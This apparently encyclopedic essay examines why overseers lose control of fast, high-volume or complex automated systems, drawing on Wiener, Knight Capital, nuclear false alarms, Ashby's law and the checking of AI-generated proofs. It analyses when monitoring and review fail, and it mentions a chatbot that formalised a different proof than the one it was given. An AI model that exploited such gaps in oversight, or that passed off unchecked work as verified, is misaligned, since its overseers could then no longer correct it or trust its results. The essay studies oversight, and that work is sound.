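# Fast automated systems that their human overseers cannot follow

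## An obedient machine that its overseers cannot follow

An automated system carries out instructions without a person performing each step. It can do harm even when it has no defect and does what people told it to do, because it may act so fast, so often or in so complex a situation that the people responsible cannot tell what is happening in time to correct it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early description of this failure in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*. Wiener (1960) warned that a machine may act too fast and too irrevocably for its operators to gather the information they would need to intervene.

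Wiener rejected both parts of the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore step in and change its course whenever they like. He conceded that people may well be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build eventually. But machines work faster than people do, so that understanding may come long after the machine has finished, when criticism is no longer useful. By the time a driver sees a wall and brakes, the car may already have hit it. Wiener said expressly that this problem can arise even with machines that are no more intelligent than humans.

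Wiener also worried that people would not understand their machines, and his example was the checkers-playing machines IBM had developed. Such a machine learned by reviewing the record of past games and adjusting the weight it gave to factors like the number of pieces and their mobility, to find the weights that best matched the games won. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that person might not have foreseen. Wiener concluded that automation causes designers and operators to lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions, and that this happens while the machine is still running and somebody could still intervene.

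Wiener connected the two worries with a comparison from neurology. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. People in charge of a fast machine can have the same problem. Their off switch works, but they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The article also uses tales about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away, and the broom keeps carrying water until he nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200 and receives it as a payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener interprets the magic in such stories as literal, fulfilling the exact words of the wish but nothing that the wisher took for granted. (He also cites the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian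 Nights*, which fits less well because that genie has vowed to destroy the fisherman.) His industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

In *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017), the journalist Doug Hill takes speed to be Wiener's most basic reason for expecting people to lose control. The text supports him, but the speed is relative. Wiener says that man and machine operate on two different time scales. Six months is hardly fast, but the owner still loses control because the bottles pile up faster than the news about them arrives. The factory also has a badly chosen purpose, which is a separate fault from the owner's late discovery of it, although Wiener treats the two together.

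Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who had written the checkers program, disagreed in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage). This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks checkers programs are rebellious, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the bottle factory, which also has no will and bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles as instructed.

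### Overseers, and where they stand

An instruction here is anything people use to settle in advance what a system will do, such as a program, a numerical target, a rule or a dial setting. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing when the system is going wrong and for correcting or stopping it. Engineers call this work supervisory control, which Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs in which people have very high levels of responsibility and very little to do.

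An automated system is autonomous when it also chooses among actions for itself, though usage varies widely. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) report that people often call a toaster automatic, a programmable thermostat automated and a thermostat that learns its owner's habits autonomous, but that no clear boundaries separate these grades. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguishes autonomous robots by their surroundings. A robot arm that paints cars repeats a fixed sequence in a place built for it, whereas an autonomous robot works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors register. On Sharkey's account, a program still controls the autonomous robot, so a robot can be autonomous in this sense and still be completely obedient.

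Three standard phrases describe whether and when an overseer can intervene in a machine's actions. Suppose Wiener's factory has a program that decides when to start each batch of bottles. With a human in the loop, the program proposes a batch and starts it only if the manager approves. With a human on the loop, the program starts batches by itself while the manager watches the stock figures and can halt the line. With a human out of the loop, the program runs all night in a locked building with no remote switch, and the manager finds out in the morning what it has made. The program and its instructions are the same in all three arrangements.

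The phrases are older than the current debate about artificial intelligence. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces them to a review that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965, which divided control systems into only two classes, those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, would like the Department of Defense to stop using the terms, partly because whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on how one draws the loop. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because he steers and switched the system on. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop, because he is watching the system do it.

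The complaint is sound, but it may not require giving up the words. Scharre and Horowitz point out that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one specifies the task. A toaster and a land mine both operate without a human in the loop once someone has set them, but the land mine is far more worrying. The factory manager who approves a production plan once a month is in the loop for the plan but may be out of it for every batch. So a phrase such as "this system has a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it specifies which action the human approves.

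DiNapoli's other main complaint, which is harder to fix, is that the labels set no standard for the quality of the human involvement. This matters for C-RAM, a weapon that the United States deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to an Army publication cited by Human Rights Watch, a human operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics quoted in the same report, says the operator can only veto and has half a second to do so, which would put the operator on the loop. With so little time, approving a target is almost the same as not vetoing it, so Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when a human is on the loop but the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

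Governments nevertheless write policy in these terms. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli cites, forbids executive agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) finds that Pentagon officials and world leaders cite a human-in-the-loop requirement for autonomous weapons in general that the relevant American directive does not contain.

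### Levels of automation

Engineers had a finer division than these three arrangements before the phrases for them became popular. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles, where an operator on the surface shares the work of searching and handling objects with a computer. Their scale has ten levels, starting with a person doing the whole job. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests an action, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person stops it. At the top level, the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anybody.

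The scale records who has the last word, but it leaves out most of what an overseer would need to use it, including time, a manageable workload and an understanding of what the machine is doing. If the computer acts unless somebody objects, the level is the same whether the factory manager has a day to object or only the half second that the C-RAM operator has. It is also the same whether she is responsible for one production line or sixty, and whether she knows exactly why the program called for another batch or sees only a green light.

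Researchers who used scales of automation levels knew that a system's level did not reveal its operators' workload or their awareness of what was going on. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that measured both during a dynamic control task. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single scale with separate levels for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work away from them. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels altogether in 2012 because different writers' levels rarely matched.

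### Too quickly, too often, too complex

What the scales omit can defeat an overseer in three separate ways, and the bottle factory will do for all of them.

The machine may act too quickly. Suppose a fault on the line ruins the moulds four seconds after a gauge first shows it, but the manager needs ten seconds to read the gauge and reach the switch. She cannot save the moulds, even though she fully understands the fault and has nothing else to do, because the intervention window (the time between the first detectable sign of trouble and irreversible harm) is shorter than her reaction time.

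The machine may also act too often. Checking a proposed batch takes the manager two minutes, so she can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If the program proposes a thousand a day, she will have to approve most of them unread or let the line stand idle, even if none is urgent or difficult.

The remaining possibility is that the situation is too complex. The program now proposes a dozen batches a day and waits for the manager to answer each one. But it bases them on glass prices, customers' forecasts and the stocks of other factories, and orders that look sensible one at a time add up to a warehouse full of bottles that nobody wants. The manager sees every action and has hours to think about it, but she lacks comprehension, which means understanding what the system is doing, why, and what will follow well enough to judge whether to step in.

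Wiener wrote mainly about speed and understanding, and little about the number of actions a machine takes. That number needs separate treatment because the remedies differ. A slower line would save the moulds. A second manager would double the number of orders that somebody reads, but she could not reach the switch any faster than the first. Neither measure would help anyone understand what the dozen daily orders add up to. Slowing the machine also removes part of the reason for using it, since Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists speed, accuracy and efficiency among the things that make a task worth handing over. Real systems can be too fast, too busy and too complex at once, and then a measure against one of these problems may leave the overseer about as helpless as before.

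For some purposes, people have already accepted that they will not follow each action a machine takes. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can operate autonomously under human supervision, for use against attacks that would leave a person too little time to respond. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision (quoted in DiNapoli). If he is right, people who want what DiNapoli and others call meaningful human control need to know what form of control can replace approving each action.

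Wiener advised being quite sure, before starting such a machine, that the purpose put into it is the purpose one really desires. That would have been hard for the factory owner, who presumably already thought he was sure. A cap on the number of unsold bottles would have been easier, because he could have set it without foreseeing the slump, and it would have stopped the line with nobody watching. Whether anything so simple is available for a missile battery or a stock exchange depends on the more general question of what people can control when they cannot follow each action.

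## Speed and volume: how much time an overseer has

An overseer can prevent harm only if she finishes her work before the intervention window closes. She has to detect that something is wrong, understand it well enough to judge it, decide what to do, and then stop or correct the system. Control is therefore timely only if

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < time to irreversible harm*

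where both sides count from the first detectable sign of trouble. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, put a similar requirement in words when they describe meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". What is adequate depends on all four terms, and a person who is quick at three of them can still be too late because of the other one.

Suppose the bottle-factory manager, who had four seconds to save the moulds and needed ten, spends three seconds noticing the gauge, two working out what it means, one deciding what to do and four reaching the switch. A siren that sounds the instant the gauge moves would save her the three seconds of noticing, but she would still need seven and would lose the moulds. To save them, the owner would also have to put the switch within her reach. He could save a little more time by telling her to press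 it whenever the siren sounds, but then she would no longer be judging anything, and wiring the siren to the switch would do the same job.

Unlike a faster alarm, a sensor that detects trouble at an earlier stage lengthens the total time available, because the first detectable sign comes sooner. This helps only if people can interpret the earlier sign, which is often fainter and easier to mistake for something harmless.

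The condition simplifies in two ways. First, it assumes that the four terms follow one another in order, but people can sometimes stop a system before they understand it. Second, it assumes a single deadline, such as the moment the moulds crack, but many harms accumulate. If a system loses money every minute, there is no single deadline, and the sum on the left determines how much its owner loses.

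### More actions than anyone can review

In a hypothetical example, a system carries out 1,000 actions an hour, and each of its two reviewers needs three minutes to check one properly. Each reviewer can check 20 an hour, so together they check 40, or 4% of the total. To look at all 1,000, each would have to review 500 an hour, which leaves 7.2 seconds per action. Checking every action properly would take 50 reviewers.

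If only two overseers check actions properly for an eight-hour day, they finish with a backlog of 7,680 actions, which would take them another 192 hours to check. If the system has to wait for their approval, it slows to 40 actions an hour.

The obvious compromise is to check a sample, which works well for common faults but misses most rare ones. If 5% of actions are faulty, a random sample of 40 from each hour's 1,000 actions will include at least one faulty action about 87% of the time, and reviewers will have a fair idea of the error rate within a day or two. But if one action in 10,000 is disastrous, the system produces a disaster about every ten hours, and each has a 4% chance of being in the sample. On average, reviewers will see their first disaster after 250 hours, having missed 24 others. If they review actions only after the system has carried them out, they will be too late to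 prevent that one as well.

Reviewers can do better than chance by choosing to check actions that are unusually large or strange. But this requires knowing in advance what a dangerous action looks like, and some faults do not show in any single action. For example, each order that filled the bottle warehouse looked sensible. A running total is better at catching this kind of fault than careful review of individual actions, however many are reviewed.

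### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market, and ultimately lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

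The orders came from a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders for trading venues. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. The change left Power Peg unable to stop sending child orders when a customer's order was complete, but the function was not in use and nobody noticed.

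In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the code in stages from 27 July but missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but Power Peg on the eighth.

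At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and rapidly sent out child orders for them, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. Senior staff immediately saw large positions building up in an internal account, but could not quickly work out where they had come from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alarms and did not display the limits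 it was meant to help people observe. It also lagged during heavy trading, which made its reports inaccurate.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so incoming orders now activated it there too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

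By the standards of the bottle factory, Knight's staff had plenty of time. The first e-mail arrived an hour and a half before the runaway trading began, and senior people noticed at once when it did. They changed the code on seven servers while the market was open, but they did not understand what the router was doing, and the change made matters worse. They presumably blamed that day's update, a sensible guess that would have been right if the fault had been in the new code. The system they failed to understand belonged entirely to Knight, whereas the Flash Crash of 2010 involved many firms' programs reacting to one another.

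How much an overseer needs to understand depends on what she intends to do. To repair the router, Knight's staff had to know about a counter that somebody had moved seven years earlier, but to disconnect it they only had to know that it was trading far beyond anything customers had asked for, provided that stopping was safe. Arguably, they should have disconnected it without waiting for a diagnosis. The SEC partly agrees, since it found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system and had none. Knight did have a figure for judging when trading was excessive, a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were piling up. But it had not linked the account to any control that could block orders, and the unwanted positions came to some $6.65 billion.

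The SEC also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that Knight lacked controls such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The firm had some warning ten months earlier, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with measures against that particular mistake. It settled with the SEC for $12 million, in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

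### Inherent and induced scarcity of time

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why people who make military decisions with the help of AI may be short of time. Scarcity is inherent when it comes from the situation. For example, a nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and the defenders cannot gain more time by reorganising. Scarcity is induced when an organisation creates it, for example because superiors expect subordinates to keep pace with a machine.

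One example of induced scarcity is the Israeli army's reported use of AI to propose bombing targets in Gaza. According to anonymous sources in the Israeli press, automation increased the number of potential targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day, superiors judged staff by how many they produced, and one source usually spent about twenty seconds on each target. In this account, the time pressure comes from how the army ran the process, not from the targets. The same is true of the invented system that takes 1,000 actions an hour. Its reviewers have 7.2 seconds per action only because somebody hired two of them and runs the machine at full speed.

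A commander can relieve an induced shortage of time by dropping a quota, adding staff or letting the machine wait. When the shortage is inherent, the commander can only try to make better use of the minutes available, which is the purpose of proposals to put AI into nuclear early warning.

### Would faster warning give leaders more time?

Early-warning systems combine satellites and radars to detect an incoming attack. American systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track launches (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026), and experts at a workshop reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) said that AI is used in parts of early warning and signals processing. Once an incoming nuclear threat is identified, an American president has tens of minutes at best to choose a response, and possibly much less, according to The War Zone's *How The Military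 Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*.

AI could warn leaders of a nuclear attack sooner and give them longer to decide and to de-escalate, because software can recognise patterns faster than people and analyse more data (Chatham House, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, 2025). General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command has argued that advanced AI would give "decision advantage" and improve deterrence (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former US official Chris McGuire says he expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning, but thinks the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Even many of the experts who think AI could destabilise nuclear command see potential benefits in better warning, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

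Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would really gain the time. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A detection system can be highly accurate on average and still raise a false alarm on a particular night, and its test results do not tell anyone which night that will be.
2. Because a false alarm could trigger an unjustified nuclear strike, people have to verify what the system reports before they act on it.
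3. Verification takes time, and AI may add to it. Such systems can make mistakes that human perception would easily avoid, and people who want to know the reasons for an alarm will struggle to get them out of an opaque system.
4. The time spent on checking may therefore cancel the time that faster detection saved, or even exceed it.

For the timing condition, AI would shorten detection and lengthen understanding. This is plausible, but the earlier steps don't fully support step 4. Officers already have to verify alarms, so AI adds checking time only to the extent that its alarms take longer to check than those from present systems. If the software saves three minutes in detection and adds two minutes of checking, leaders gain a minute. Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate either quantity, and they claim only to have raised legitimate doubts. AI might also speed up verification, which Agahi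 lists among the things it could improve.

Past false alarms show how long checking can take. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 47-cent computer chip caused screens at American command centres to show Soviet missiles that did not exist. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructs the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). At 2:25 a.m. a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. At 2:27 the command ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. A minute later NORAD, the air defence command that received data from all the satellites and radars, reported that no sensor had detected anything.

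That should have ended the alert, but false missiles kept appearing on the screens. At 2:49 the duty officer at the Pentagon raised the matter to a higher-level conference, although a report to the Senate found that all the command posts were by then convinced the data were wrong. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off at 2:51, and Strategic Air Command did not end its alert until 2:58. People had the right answer after three minutes but took another thirty to act on it fully, so the episode lasted longer than a missile's flight. Faster detection would have made no difference, because the displays had changed at once. Podvig thinks a call to NORAD would be even less conclusive if the screen showed an AI system's assessment and NORAD did not know how the system had produced it.

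### Petrov's judgement

Three years later, a Soviet officer identified a false alarm much faster. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites when a siren went off and the computer reported the launch of an American missile. Within minutes it had reported five. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, his crew found no malfunction in the equipment or software, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he reached this verdict less than five minutes after the alarm began, and that he and his crew spent 15 seconds of that time in shock.

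Accounts differ on what persuaded Petrov. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, stress his belief that nobody starts a nuclear war with just five missiles. In an Associated Press interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), the deciding point is that the slower but more reliable ground radars had not confirmed a launch. Podvig adds that the system was new and that its operators knew it could raise false alarms. These reasons are compatible, and Petrov may well have had all of them in mind. He was still far from certain, and told the interviewer that he had been "only 50/50".

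Petrov's case partly supports Amoroso and colleagues. The computer quickly raised a false alarm, routine checks of the machine found no fault, and Petrov had minutes to decide. The probable cause, sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensors, became clear only afterwards. If Petrov had tried to find out why the computer was reporting missiles, he would have run out of time.

Petrov did not need to find out, though, because he could compare the alarm with things he knew independently of the algorithm, which took him less than five minutes. The opacity of AI is therefore a smaller obstacle than the argument suggests if officers have other evidence to check an alarm against. They may not always have it. The faulty chip in 1980 put 2,020 missiles on one display, and if Petrov's computer had reported that many, he would have lost his best-known reason for disbelieving it. He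 also knew that his system was unreliable. A more accurate system would give fewer false alarms, but an officer who faced one would have less reason to doubt it.

The history of the Soviet satellites is probably better evidence than Petrov's own decision on whether earlier warning gives leaders more time to decide. Forden and colleagues write that the ground radars gave Soviet leaders up to about 15 minutes and that the satellites were an attempt to extend this to perhaps 30. Podvig, one of those colleagues, argues in his 2025 paper that the satellites could not increase the time for a decision. They could corroborate an attack, but launching missiles on satellite warning alone would have been extremely risky, and the radars detected incoming missiles only late. The satellites could detect a launch minutes before the radars did, and leaders could presumably have used those minutes to get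 to their telephones, but they still had to wait for the radars. This is essentially what Amoroso and colleagues predict for AI.

Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov saved the world is exaggerated. The alarm appears to have gone up the chain of command automatically, so others could also have recognised it as false. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. On a warning alone, the General Staff would at most have sent a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general interviewed by the Associated Press, also played down Petrov's role, though he thought the leadership would have waited for the radars. On either account, there would probably have been another check if Petrov had made a mistake.

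The Soviet leadership could wait because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack. The distinction between inherent and induced scarcity is therefore less sharp than Amoroso and colleagues make it. A missile's flight time is inherent, but it sets a deadline for the decision only if a government chooses to plan on launching before the missile lands. Russian doctrine has mentioned such a launch since 2020, although Podvig doubts that this makes it the preferred option.

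Faster warning could also tempt governments to shorten the deadline. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI detection may cut decision times as states rush to automate and speed up their responses. It wants states to use AI to create time for accurate decisions instead. There is little sign yet of such a rush in the United States, where AI for nuclear operations is a lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to Scharre and Depp in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*.

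## What an overseer has to understand

Extra minutes of warning help an overseer only if she understands enough to use them. She may need to understand the system's internal workings, its reasons for a particular action, the situation in which it is acting, or the likely outcome.

People often have one of these and lack another. Petrov did not know why his computer was reporting missiles, but he knew enough about the situation to doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. Knight Capital's staff could see the results of the trades accumulating in an account but could not find out why the system was making them. The manager of the bottle factory might know that the program ordered another batch because customers had raised their forecasts, without knowing that the forecasts were wrong.

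### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, gave the standard account of what it means to know what is going on in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together for one's purposes, and projecting what will happen next. An overseer needs all three to judge whether to step in.

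Suppose the factory manager counts 900 pallets of bottles in the warehouse. If she doesn't know that it normally holds 300, she has perceived the problem without understanding it. Even if she realises that the factory is making more than it sells, she may not work out that the warehouse will be full by Thursday. That would be a failure of projection, like the one Knight's technology team made when it removed the new code.

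Experience sometimes lets people skip a level, and Endsley has since said that the levels need not come in strict order. A worker who has heard a certain rattle a dozen times may know that a mould is about to crack without knowing what causes the rattle. But that prediction may be wrong if the rattle one day has a different cause.

### From comprehension to control

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, define human oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene, which makes understanding part of oversight by definition. A definition does not show that anyone needs the understanding, though. The usual argument that they do is this:

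1. An overseer can correct a system only if she recognises that it has gone wrong.
2. She can recognise that it has gone wrong only if she understands the situation.
3. Therefore she does not control what she does not understand.

The conclusion follows only if "understand" means understanding the same thing throughout the argument. To see that something is wrong, an overseer plausibly must understand the situation, and probably the likely outcome too. But people who repeat the conclusion often mean understanding a system's internal workings, as when they say that nobody controls neural networks because nobody knows how they work inside. The argument doesn't support that claim, because a driver who knows nothing about gearboxes can still see that the car is heading for a ditch and steer away.

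### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A regulator is a person or device that keeps some result within bounds despite disturbances. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby described one requirement for a regulator, his law of requisite variety. Roughly, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different treatment.

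Suppose the glass in the bottle factory can drift from its target temperature in four ways, and the furnace has four settings to correct it. The table gives the final temperature, in degrees above or below target.

| Drift | Heat by 20 | Heat by 10 | Cool by 10 | Cool by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 too cold | 0 | −10 | −30 | −40 |
| 10 too cold | +10 | 0 | −20 | −30 |
| 10 too hot | +30 | +20 | 0 | −10 |
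| 20 too hot | +40 | +30 | +10 | 0 |

With all four settings, the manager can always bring the glass back to target. If only "heat by 20" and "cool by 10" work, she can do so for two of the drifts, but the other two leave the glass at least 10 degrees too hot or too cold. Within each column of this table, every drift leads to a different final temperature. Ashby showed that in such a case

*number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses*

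so four drifts and two settings must produce at least two different final temperatures, however skilful the manager is.

If she gets all four settings back but has a lamp that shows only "cold" or "hot" instead of the thermometer, she has to treat both cold drifts alike and both hot drifts alike, so she is no better off than she was with two settings. Understanding matters here because it lets her tell apart the disturbances that need different responses, and she can do that without knowing why the furnace drifted.

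Ashby's bound does not apply if one response leads to the same outcome whatever the disturbance. Switching the furnace off, for example, lets the glass go cold in every case. For the same reason, Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. The outcome still has to be tolerable, and a factory may not want a furnace full of solid glass.

The law limits an overseer more if she can only approve or reject what a system proposes. She then has only two responses, even if a proposal can be wrong in fifty ways, and rejecting is useful only if doing nothing is safe.

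### Checking the result instead of the steps

Overseers may not need to understand how a system reached a result if they can check the result itself. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if they could never have found the two numbers.

The mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 is a very favourable test of this objection, because nobody comes to harm while mathematicians take their time. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*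 (2026). A person still has to read the statement of the theorem to make sure that the Lean version means what mathematicians mean by it, but she can leave the proof to the computer, however long it is.

Human readers struggled with some of the manuscripts. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean could still establish the theorem even if nobody understood the proof, so the objection is right to that extent.

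Results without a machine check were less certain. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two. OpenAI revised fourteen more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. In the same Infobae article, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but worries about the proofs that Lean has not checked, which are more than half. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and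 said that only one had been formally verified.

Even a successful Lean check does not show that the informal argument behind the Lean proof is sound. For example, in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they told the chatbot to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof, so anyone who took the Lean check as a check of the original argument would have wrongly accepted that argument.

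Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this general kind in a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, which OpenAI had announced in September. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. One estimate in the written paper uses four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five because it rests on a different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. One of them, Anders Hansen, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports both views). So the Lean check supports the theorem, but a reader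 who wants to rely on the paper's reasoning has to check that reasoning separately.

Checking outcomes also requires a standard that does not come from the system itself. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bibliography. An entry for an invented paper can look exactly like an entry for a real one, so a checker has to search the literature to tell them apart. Having ten checkers read the same bibliography does not remove the need for that search.

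The check also has to come before the harm. Li and colleagues want a check before every irreversible action, with checks spaced according to how reliable the system is. If each step has probability *p* of being right, given that the earlier ones were, then all *L* steps in a run are right with probability *p* to the power *L*. At 95% per step, the chance of a run with no mistakes is about 51% for 13 steps and 49% for 14.

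Formal proofs meet these requirements well, because a person can specify the statement in advance and nobody has to use the theorem until a computer has checked it. Missile warnings meet them poorly, because nobody can be certain a warning is true until the missiles land or fail to arrive, and any earlier check depends on understanding the situation.

### Confining a system nobody understands

A farmer can keep a bull in a field without knowing what the bull will do next. Similarly, the cap on unsold bottles would have limited the factory owner's losses even if he did not know how the program planned production. In Ashby's terms, limiting what a system can do removes rows from the table, so the overseer has fewer disturbances to deal with.

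A fence works without predicting what the system will do, which is an advantage because such prediction is not always possible. Li and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will keep to a fixed goal forever. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which Alan Turing proved impossible.

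An overseer has to understand the limits placed on a system, including how strong they are and whether they are in force. Knight had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything. The overseer also needs to know what harm the system can do without exceeding its limits. A factory that stays under its cap can still fill the permitted space with cracked bottles, and a program that can place only small orders can still place a million of them.

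Confinement can therefore work even if people don't understand the system, as long as they understand the boundary and can accept anything that happens inside it. It works much less well when the danger lies in the output that people want from the system. A program that only advises a general on targets may have no access to weapons, but its advice has effects outside the boundary every time he follows it.

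### Relying on experts

People fly in aircraft they could not design and let surgeons perform operations on them that they could not follow. They can sometimes rely on a machine in the same way. Being able to rely on it is a reason to give up control, but it does not let them control the machine without understanding it. A surgical patient controls whether to have the operation and who performs it, but she has no control once she is under the anaesthetic.

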